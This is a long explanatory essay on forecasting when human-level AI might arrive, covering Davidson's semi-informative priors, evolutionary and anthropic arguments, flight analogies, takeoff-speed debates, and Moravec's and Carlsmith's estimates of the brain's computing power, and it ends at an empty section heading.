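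A common objection is that if AGI would change society as much as its supporters expect, it belongs with events that hardly ever happen. Davidson turns this objection into a probability by using transformative technologies as the reference class. He counts two such events, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, in about 10,000 years. Simple division would give a chance of 1 in 5,000 per year. He instead assumes that such events are more likely in years when technology improves faster, as it does now, and gets a chance of between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40 for 1957. AGI is only one way to transform society, so its own chance must be lower.

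The assumption about technological progress makes the estimate at least about forty times higher than simple division would. A critic who thinks great transformations are rare for some other reason could reject the assumption, and the cap on the probability of AGI would then be far lower. The estimate also depends on how many past events are counted, and it halves if the Industrial Revolution is the only one.

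The third class, ambitious technologies that scientists are pursuing, limits how high the first-trial probability can be. There are many such technologies, and if each deserved a high first-trial probability, several should arrive every decade. In the full report, Davidson supposes that there are ten such projects and expects less than half a success in ten years, which he translates into a cap of 1/100. If he expected less than a quarter of a success, the cap would be 1/300. For the conjectures, he uses the yearly rate at which mathematicians have settled them, though he considers this class the least informative about AGI.

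Davidson uses judgment to combine the classes and puts the first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with a central figure of 1/300. The central figure gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and an 18 percent chance by 2100. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, mistakenly gives his first-trial probability as 4 percent. Davidson says others could reasonably choose figures three times higher or lower.

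### Counting effort instead of years

Counting calendar years gives 1957, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when many thousands did. Davidson therefore also counts trials by how fast research grows. The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2014, so he counts a year of growth at roughly that rate as one trial. The number of AI papers grew by about 11 percent a year in the two decades before 2019. At that rate, each year of AI research counts as about 2.6 trials.

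The faster count increases both the number of past failures and the number of future chances to succeed. There were about 164 failed trials by the end of 2020, and another 41 trials would follow by 2036. With a central first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success by 2036 is roughly 1 − 463/504, or 8 percent, twice the result for calendar years. Davidson's range is 2 to 15 percent.

Davidson counts percentage growth in total research effort because he expects diminishing returns, so going from 100 to 200 researcher-years counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The Coefficient Giving report also tests a version in which every researcher-year is a trial. If the field kept growing exponentially, that version would give the same probability of success in the next year after a million years of failure as after a thousand, and Davidson rejects it.

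His other measure is the computation used in the largest training run. OpenAI had found that developers needed only 1/44 as much computation as seven years earlier to reach the same score on an image-recognition test. The computation needed had halved about five and a half times while total research effort roughly doubled. Davidson infers that 1 percent more research is equivalent to about 5 percent more computation, so a 20 percent increase in computation counts as one trial. He also tries setting the first-trial probability from the computation of a human brain or of evolution. Averaging these methods gives a 15 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 2 to 22 percent.

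### The combined forecast

For his overall estimate, Davidson gives 30 percent weight to each of the versions based on calendar years, researchers and computation, and 10 percent to the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. Because nobody had built AGI by 2020, he then shifts weight from versions that made it likely by that year to versions that made it unlikely.

The size of the adjustment depends on how optimistic the versions were. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. By 2020, according to the Coefficient Giving report, the weights should be about 7, 36 and 56 percent. Updating the weights would lower the forecast for 2036 from 9.5 percent to 5.4 percent.

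Starting with a higher probability of success on the first trial can leave a forecaster more confident, after many failures, that AGI is impossible. If a forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible and a first-trial probability of 1/10, sixty-four failures raise the chance of impossibility to 67 percent. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, they raise it only to 23 percent.

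Davidson's combined estimate is an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1 to 18 percent) and a 20 percent chance by 2100 (range 5 to 35 percent). Epoch AI reads the same curve as reaching 10 percent in about 2044 and 50 percent only after 2100. The probability rises by 8 percentage points in the first sixteen years and by only 12 in the next sixty-four because Davidson assumes that the number of researchers and the computation for the largest run will grow quickly until 2036 and more slowly afterward.

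### Are the trials really independent?

The model treats AI research as a series of independent attempts, each with the same chance of success. But real research builds on earlier work, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson discusses this objection at greater length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser's review.

One answer in the Coefficient Giving report is to try more realistic models. In one, AGI needs several separate parts, and researchers must solve them all. The report keeps the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25 percent, so that only the timing changes. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 percent with one part to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred, because needing more parts makes success less likely in the early decades and moves some of the probability into later ones. If researchers must finish the steps in order, the annual chances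 after about fifty years are still within a factor of two of the simple model's.

These models agree because none of them includes any information about how many parts are left, which could be just one. Davidson's calculations show how much the number of parts matters. Suppose researchers have worked on three independent parts since 1956 and solved none of them, and each has Laplace's generous 20 percent chance of being solved by 2036. The chance of solving all three by then is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, and it rises to 22 percent by 2120.

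His answer works for someone who knows nothing about the state of the field. A critic who can name several abilities that AI still lacks, and show that progress on one doesn't help with the others, has good reason to assign a much lower probability. If progress on one usually brings progress on the rest, multiplying the abilities' separate probabilities is wrong and the critic's case is much weaker.

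Davidson also argues that any other reasonable curve would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two, as long as the forecaster kept the same views about how hard AGI is and how fast research will grow. He calls this argument inconclusive.

### When did the effort begin?

The start date determines how many failures count. Starting in 2000, roughly when Coefficient Giving's report says hardware comparable to a human brain first became affordable, would remove 44 failures. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then rise from 8.9 to 12 percent if the first-trial probability is 1/100, but only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent if it is 1/300. The start date matters more for the faster-growing measures. With a start in 2000 and other optimistic assumptions, the forecast is 25 percent when Davidson counts researchers and 28 percent when he counts computation.

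People have also tried to automate their work since ancient times. If the count starts in 5000 BC, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2 percent, whatever the first-trial probability is. But a year in the Bronze Age brought much less technological progress than a year does now. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 3 percent, not far below the original 4.2 percent.

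The reviewers' alternative reference classes raise a similar problem. Besides ancient ambitions such as immortality, they suggested hard business problems and the time between the first idea for a technology and its realization, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Davidson grants that his choice was subjective and says he looked for classes that supported both higher and lower estimates. Under his method, an ancient ambition would also have an earlier start, a lower first-trial probability and a larger chance of being impossible than AGI. We already know that general intelligence can exist because humans have it.

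### What the forecast leaves out

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began. Each year this person learns how many researchers there are, how much computation they use and whether anyone has built AGI. They never learn what AI systems can do.

In 2021, he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were far from AGI. For people who were sure that AGI would not arrive by 2025, the Coefficient Giving report therefore lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. No system met his definition by the end of 2025, so his assumptions now give a forecast of 4.6 percent.

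Leaving out this evidence can also make the forecast too low. The model counts 2021 to 2025 as five more years of failure, although by METR's measurements the length of tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every seven months. No new capability short of AGI will raise the forecast. Davidson offers his result as a starting point and expects readers to adjust it. He noted in 2021 that surveys of experts gave higher probabilities than his model.

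The method is also not very sensitive to the definition of AGI. Davidson concedes that his judgments about reference classes might not change if the definition became slightly easier or harder to meet. He also has not tested the method on past technologies. He suggests listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking whether the method would have given well-calibrated forecasts for them, but he leaves that to future research.

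### The billion-dollar assumption

In his central forecast, Davidson assumes that spending on the largest training run will reach $1 billion by 2036, a figure he calls conservative, and that computation will be a hundred times cheaper by then. The largest training run as of 2020, for the language model GPT-3, used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and cost around $4.6 million. Davidson's assumptions imply a run of about 6.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, nearly 22,000 times as large.

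Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but growth in the computation used gives an indirect check. Sarma and colleagues estimate that this computation grows fourfold to sixfold a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-3, the largest run would reach the level Davidson gave for 2036 in 2026 or 2027. If computation became cheaper at the rate he assumed, fourfold growth would mean that spending tripled each year and passed $1 billion in about 2025. The true cost would be lower than this estimate if prices fell faster.

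Spending is a decade ahead of schedule, so when trials are counted in computation, most of those Davidson expected by 2036 have already failed. The early spending is therefore not in itself a reason to raise the forecast. The chance of AGI by 2036 now depends on how much further computation grows.

His formula can give a rough answer. He counts each 20 percent increase in computation as one trial, starting from the amount a dollar could buy in 1956. If computation has grown fourfold a year since GPT-3, about 270 trials will have failed by the end of 2026. Doubling the computation for the largest run every year until 2036 would add 38 more trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance that one of those 38 succeeds is about 6 percent. Fourfold annual growth over the same decade would raise the chance to about 12 percent, but at Davidson's prices a single training run would then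 cost nearly $200 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Even with annual doubling, a run would cost about $190 billion by 2036.

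## Does evolution show that human-level intelligence is within engineers' reach?

Davidson's forecast leaves a 10 percent chance that nobody can ever build human-level AI. A common reply is that evolution produced the human brain without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to build an equally capable machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1970s that AI researchers were in the same position as the first aviators, who knew from birds, bats and insects that things heavier than air can fly.

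### From an evolved brain to an engineered one

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument in two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. The second is that if evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) quote and examine these premises in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*

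The first premise is only that some arrangement of matter can have human intelligence. The argument's timing depends entirely on the words "before long", which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests mean "within centuries". He thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He was cautious because he thought nobody in the history of AI research had come close to finding the right algorithms.

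Shulman and Bostrom break the second premise into three steps:

1. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not extremely hard for evolution.
2. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
3. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Only the last step concerns timing, and it gives no date. The sun proves that fusion can release energy, yet nobody has built a fusion power station. The second step depends on some confidence in engineers, which has to come from evidence other than evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if we had enough confidence in engineers, evolution would be irrelevant, because we would expect engineers to be able to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

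In another version of the argument, engineers evolve intelligent programs on computers. The date of human-level AI then depends on computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that another century of Moore's law would not supply enough to simulate all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past, though shortcuts could reduce the computation needed by an unknown amount. Both versions also assume that human intelligence was not an extraordinary fluke.

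### Would we know if we were a fluke?

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", small improvements lead all the way from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Under "Hard Intelligence", human-level intelligence requires so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life.

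In both cases, everyone who asks the question will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, because there is nobody to ask it on planets where evolution failed to. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. It makes our own existence poor evidence of how likely evolution is to produce intelligence.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How did the coin land?

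Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should treat yourself as one observer picked at random from your reference class. (Here the term means a set of observers, such as all humans, instead of a set of past cases.) If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, only 1 percent of people are. The probability of heads is therefore

1 ÷ (1 + 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99 percent.

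The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, you should favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you see your room number, you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning your room number then favors heads by a factor of a hundred, which brings you back to even odds.

Every evolved intelligent being comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, however hard that was. Under SSA alone, our existence is therefore not evidence about whether intelligence is hard to evolve, provided the universe is big enough for it to have evolved somewhere in either case. If we add SIA, our existence favors Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>, because that hypothesis would produce that many more observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favored Hard Intelligence by a trillion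 trillion to one, the odds against Hard Intelligence would still be 10<sup>976</sup> to one.

That certainty rests on almost no biological evidence. SIA also implies that if there is any chance that infinitely many observers like us exist, then they certainly do. People who accept such conclusions elsewhere can accept this one, and for them the fluke objection fails. Everyone else needs evidence that isn't distorted by the selection effect.

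### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Our existence guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any step happened twice. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability, is therefore evidence that the ability is fairly easy to evolve, even under the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and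 can recognize themselves in mirrors. Because abilities like these evolved in such distant lineages, their evolution from a worm's nervous system was probably not a fluke.

Shulman and Bostrom point out several ways that the evolution of intelligence could still have depended on luck. All these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the evolution of the first neurons could have been very improbable. Eyes similarly evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that evolution could never have extended to human level, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being any closer to general intelligence.

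Human-level intelligence could evolve easily and still usually exist in only one species at a time, because the first species to develop technology may drive its rivals extinct or occupy their niche. The absence of other living species at human level is therefore weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems.

In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists possibilities that the animal evidence does not rule out. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step up from a crow or chimpanzee may be very hard, or the common ancestor may by luck have had an unusually extensible brain.

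### What the timing suggests

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, close to the roughly 5.5 billion years that the planet can support life. The typical time needed could have been almost anything, so it would be a coincidence if it matched how long a planet stays habitable. If it were much shorter, we should expect to have appeared earlier. If it were much longer, intelligence would not evolve on most planets, but on the few where it did, it would still appear while the planet was habitable. Carter concluded that the typical time is probably much longer, which makes intelligence rare.

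The timing also limits how many "hard steps" there were, meaning steps that would each normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. In the simplest model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish at least 1.1 billion years before the end is

(4.4 ÷ 5.5)<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.21,

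which matches a figure calculated by Robin Hanson. With twenty steps, it falls to about 1 percent. Earth's history is therefore unlikely to contain dozens of hard steps.

The model also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps and the last one completed human intelligence, the chance that any of the other six also fell within those 6 million years is about 6 × 6 ÷ 4,400, or 0.8 percent.

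But the timing of evolution's steps is almost no evidence of how hard each one was. Hanson compares evolution to people who have one hour to pick five locks, where we hear only from those who succeed. Among them, a lock that would take a million years on average is picked about as quickly as one that would take ten hours. A single evolutionary step as hard as the million-year lock would make human intelligence a fluke.

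It also matters where the hard steps fall, because an improbable event in the chemistry of early cells is no obstacle to engineers who have electricity and computer chips. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence offers perhaps moderate support for the evolutionary argument under SSA and strong support under SIA.

### Did engineers have to copy the bird?

Some people accept that human-level AI is possible but think it is far off because the brain is so complicated. Simple Heart's *Why Brains Beat AI* cites the brain's complexity, plasticity and social learning. Kokotajlo replies in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the brain would be complicated even if a simple neural network ten times its size could do the same job. A brain that large would use ten times the energy and make birth even more difficult. Natural selection therefore favored intricate ways of saving space and energy,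 which engineers may not need.

Kokotajlo compares this with flight. In the late 1800s, a skeptic could have pointed out that nobody knew how birds soared without flapping or stayed stable in the air. He argues that the decade in which people first flew depended mainly on engines' power-to-weight ratio. He guessed this before he had the data. An assistant then collected figures for historical engines, which showed that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo suggests that network size and training time could play the same role in AI.

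Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence, since it is one case and his assistant could not find figures for many engines. Engine power was also not enough by itself, since Langley's full-size machine had a more powerful engine than the Wrights' and still failed. The Wrights studied birds, but they had to understand only lift and control, not feathers or flapping. The post *brains planes blimps and algorithms* describes how they built simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels.

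Engineers didn't have to match a bird's efficiency to build aircraft. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares flyers by mass times distance per joule.

| Flyer | Efficiency (kg·m per joule) |
|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 |
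| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 |

By the midpoints of these ranges, the albatross was about fifty times as efficient as the first successful airplane. It is still two to eight times as efficient as a 747. The gap depends on whether the measure accounts for weight. A monarch butterfly travels at least 3,000 times as far on a joule as the best machine in the 2020 comparison if weight is ignored.

In an updated version of the comparison, AI Impacts (2020) reversed its conclusion after adding the Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone, with a score of 111.7. That score is misleading because AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the length of a 56,000-kilometer flight by the energy in a single battery charge, although the sun kept recharging the battery. The flight lasted about 62 days. If the drone drained its battery every night, its score would be at most 1.8, which is within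 the range of scores for the albatross. The albatross's score is also inflated, because it leaves out the energy the bird gets from the wind.

Physics explains why large birds and airliners perform so similarly. Life Itself's *Planes II*, an online edition of a chapter by the physicist David MacKay, derives the maximum range of anything that flies:

range = engine efficiency × fuel's share of total weight × lift-to-drag ratio × *C*/*g*

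*C*/*g*, the energy in a kilogram of fuel divided by the acceleration due to gravity, is about 4,000 kilometers for both body fat and jet fuel. The lift-to-drag ratio is about 20 for an albatross and 18 for a 747. If the engine or muscle is one-third efficient and fuel makes up nearly half the weight, the range is roughly 13,000 kilometers, regardless of size. A bar-tailed godwit has flown 11,000 kilometers without stopping, and a 747 has flown 16,560.

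Nobody has a formula like this for intelligence, so we don't know whether size and training time matter most. The analogy is also weaker because flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Our existence guaranteed that we would find human-level intelligence, but not that we would find flying animals, since we don't descend from any of them.

The goals also differ. An airplane is useful even though it can't land on a branch, catch fish or heal its own wing. Human-level AI has to match people at virtually every cognitive task, so building it is more like building an artificial albatross. The airplane analogy better fits transformative AI, Kokotajlo's main subject, because AI with only some human abilities could still transform the world.

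Kokotajlo accepted that a skeptic could make a good case by naming an ability that AI needs and showing that it won't follow soon after networks become large enough. His example was learning from little data. The skeptic could argue that an AI system can't bankrupt thousands of companies while learning to run one, that researchers had tried for decades to make machines learn as efficiently as people, and that larger networks might not close the gap. Kokotajlo was not persuaded. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight had to wait until machines matched birds' energy efficiency, which proved unnecessary, or their control in the air, which proved easier than expected.

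### From chimpanzees to humans

A human brain is only three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have developed science and built cities. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo describes how some people infer that AI may also start to improve very quickly at some point, since humans became so much more capable within a few million years. Developers could soon increase the size of their networks by a similar factor. A network four times as large, trained on four times as much data, needs about sixteen times the computation, which takes two years to reach if computation grows fourfold a year.

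This inference assumes that brain size made the difference. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expects AI to improve more gradually, because someone will build a slightly worse version of a powerful system first. According to the post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that natural selection favors fitness, not intelligence as such. Chimpanzees therefore don't show what a brain of their size could do if selection had favored scientific reasoning. AI developers do select for useful reasoning, so AI at an equivalent stage could already be valuable. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

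One difficulty for his answer is that a few simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. These changes may have failed to evolve for millions of years because culture brought little immediate advantage. If AI developers overlook a similarly simple change, finding it later could produce a jump in AI capabilities. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* agrees that such changes probably existed but asks why we should expect humans to miss them. Developers have more foresight than natural selection, but they still may not try every simple idea early. Ngo himself moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

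*Takeoff speeds, the chimps analogy, and the Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis* discusses a rival explanation, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, in which humans pulled ahead of other animals because they learn so much from one another. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that animals go through billions of learning steps in a lifetime and that nearly all of what they learn disappears when they die. Humans can pass much of it on, so each generation starts with more knowledge than the last. A human who grew up without language or teachers would not invent science, despite having a brain several times the size of a chimpanzee's.

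If culture explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, AI is unlikely to repeat that leap, because developers already train their systems on a large share of what humans have written. AI systems might still gain from a faster kind of culture, since one system could pass what it learned directly to thousands of copies. How much they would gain depends on how well they can turn shared experience into new knowledge, which we can't infer from the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

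## Does machine hardware matching the brain tell us when AI will match people?

Moravec's method gives a date for human-level AI, unlike a comparison of human and chimpanzee brain sizes. He treated the brain as a computer and estimated how many operations it performs per second. He then extrapolated the falling price of computing to find the year when a machine that fast would become affordable. If the software is ready by then, human-level AI arrives in about the same year.

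### From the retina to the brain

Nobody can measure the brain's speed directly, so Moravec started with a part whose work engineers had already programmed computers to do. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does more than detect light. Its cells also pick out edges and movement, and about a million nerve fibers carry the results to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the retina processes ten images of a million points each per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or movement at one point, so a computer doing the retina's job would have to perform

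1,000,000 points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If all of it computes as densely as the retina does, a computer needs 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second to match it.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did work that would have taken a general-purpose computer about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second. That is one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent measure of that fraction, so the chess comparison is only weak support for his estimate.

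Scaling up from the retina is the least certain step. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons, which gave only 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) explains that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is thin and highly specialized, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He counted about 10<sup>8</sup> small groups of neurons in the cortex, each linked to 1 percent of the others, for a total of 10<sup>14</sup> links. If each link carries 100 signals per second and each signal counts as one instruction, the cortex performs 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's volume-based estimate. Moravec replied that the retina could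 mislead in either direction. Evolution may have packed it unusually tightly because vision matters so much, or it may be less efficient than the rest of the brain because it has to be transparent.

### From a speed to a date

By 1998, the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He thought nobody would use such a machine to imitate one person when people were much cheaper. He therefore looked for the date when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000.

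By his account, $1,000 bought about 10<sup>6</sup> instructions per second in 1990. Reaching 10<sup>14</sup> takes a hundred-million-fold improvement, or 26.6 doublings. He reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Starting from 1990, those rates give very different dates:

- doubling every 12 months: about 2017
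- doubling every 18 months: about 2030
- doubling every two years: about 2043

Moravec expected home computers to reach the brain's speed before 2030. If the brain is ten times as fast as he estimated, computers would need 3.3 more doublings to match it, which would delay that date by only five years at the middle rate of doubling.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same approach. According to Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil expected computing power like the brain's by 2020 and strong AI, meaning AI at least as intelligent as a human, by 2030. He allowed the extra decade because developers would need fast computers before they could write the software. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also started from the brain's operations per second. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that in about 2000 both men predicted AGI, which it loosely defines as "AI that can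 do almost everything", for the late 2020s.

### What did Moravec predict?

The same post says that in 1988 Moravec predicted AGI for 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an essay arguing that such estimates never work, also attributes that date to him. If he did predict that, his forecast was wrong.

In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano traced the date to a sentence in *Mind Children*, where Moravec wrote that, if computing kept improving at the same rate, $10 million supercomputers would reach the necessary 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers would do so by 2030. Those dates are for hardware. For intelligence, the book has a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which implies 2028. The book's opening, as Kirkus Reviews quotes it, predicts that robots with human intelligence will be common "within fifty years",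 or by 2038.

The 2010 date is therefore a misreading, but an understandable one, because a reader could assume that human-level AI would become possible as soon as the first computer had enough power. Christiano thought the surrounding text implied large effects from AI sometime between 2010 and 2030.

Moravec's later summaries of his 1988 forecast don't quite match the book. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, gives the price of the personal computer as $10,000. His forecasts also changed over time:

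| Year of forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 10<sup>12</sup> | millions of linked microprocessors, costing billions of dollars | as little as ten years, with a crash program |
| around 1980 | 10<sup>12</sup> | multimillion-dollar supercomputer | about twenty years |
| 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | personal computer | about 2028 |
| 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | $1,000 computer | hardware before 2030, humanlike competence about 2038 |

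The first two forecasts depended on spending that never came, so their failure is weak evidence against the method. The last two are harder to excuse. In both 1988 and 1998, Moravec predicted humanlike machines in forty years. The date slipped because he had raised his estimate of the computation needed, and faster progress in hardware only partly made up for the increase.

His other forecasts from the 1990s are similar. According to Elon University's archive of predictions, he said in 1995 that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robots with computers performing 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050. Both targets include physical skill, so they are harder to reach than human-level AI.

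In 2026 a journalist from *New York* magazine asked Moravec whether his 1988 prediction still held. He replied that things were more or less on track and would not take much longer, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026).

### Carlsmith's four methods

In 2020, the researcher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence on the brain's speed for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) says he consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

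One method adds up the work of the brain's parts. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, reproducing all of them takes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. A second method, following Moravec, scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate.

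The third method uses the brain's power consumption to set an upper limit on its computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more FLOP per second than that. The fourth method compares how quickly brains and computers move information internally.

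These methods disagree partly because they measure different things. The energy limit is a maximum, and the brain may compute far more slowly than physics allows. Moving information is also different from processing it. Neuroscientists also don't know how much biological detail a computer has to copy. One FLOP may be enough to imitate a synapse if it does little more than multiply a signal by a number, but the computer needs many more if the chemistry inside each cell matters to thought. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He gives a less than 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

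Nvidia rates its B200, an AI chip that it announced in 2024, at about 2.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. The company's chief executive said that year that such chips would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000 each, matching the brain would take:

| Brain's speed in FLOP per second | B200 chips needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | less than one | $35,000 |
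| 10<sup>17</sup> | about 45 | $1.6 million |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | about 450,000 | $16 billion |

These are peak speeds, which chips often fall short of because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Still, they show how quickly a high estimate can stop seeming prohibitive. In 2015, Dettmers put the brain at about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second and thought this placed it out of reach for the century.

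### When the hardware arrived

By most of these estimates, the fastest computers matched the brain long ago. Supercomputers passed 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second in the late 1990s, when AI could beat the world chess champion but could not reliably drive a car. In 2004, engineers at Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers to reach more than 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second for about $6 million, so Moravec's 1988 forecast for the $10 million supercomputer came true years early. In 2005, several self-driving cars completed a 132-mile desert course.

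A $30 million IBM machine had passed 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second by about 2008, according to the Foresight Institute, and IBM's Roadrunner reached 10<sup>15</sup> that year. Yet *Rise of the Robots*, the 2008 version of Moravec's article in Scientific American, still called computers "no match" for humans at recognition and navigation. Anyone who expected human-level AI as soon as one computer matched the brain would already have been wrong by well over a decade.

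Moravec's own test was affordability, and his record on that is better. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the 1988 price forecast "remarkably accurate". If operations on a graphics chip count, the forecast was too cautious. In 2017 Nvidia began selling a $699 graphics card that it rated at about 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, slightly above the 10<sup>13</sup> that Moravec had expected a $1,000 computer to reach by 2030. His 1998 target was ten times higher, at 10<sup>14</sup>. At the B200's price, $1,000 buys about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second, a little over half of that target.

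Kurzweil's hardware date was too early. He estimated that the brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. At the B200's price, $1,000 still buys less than a hundredth of that.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says the method has a "surprisingly good track record" compared with what others at the time would probably have said. This has some support, since Moravec wrote in 1998 that many long-time AI researchers found a few centuries more believable. But the post's three forecasters were chosen after AI had begun to advance quickly, and others may have used the same method and done worse. Good forecasts of computer prices also don't show that the dates for intelligence are right.

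### Does the software follow?

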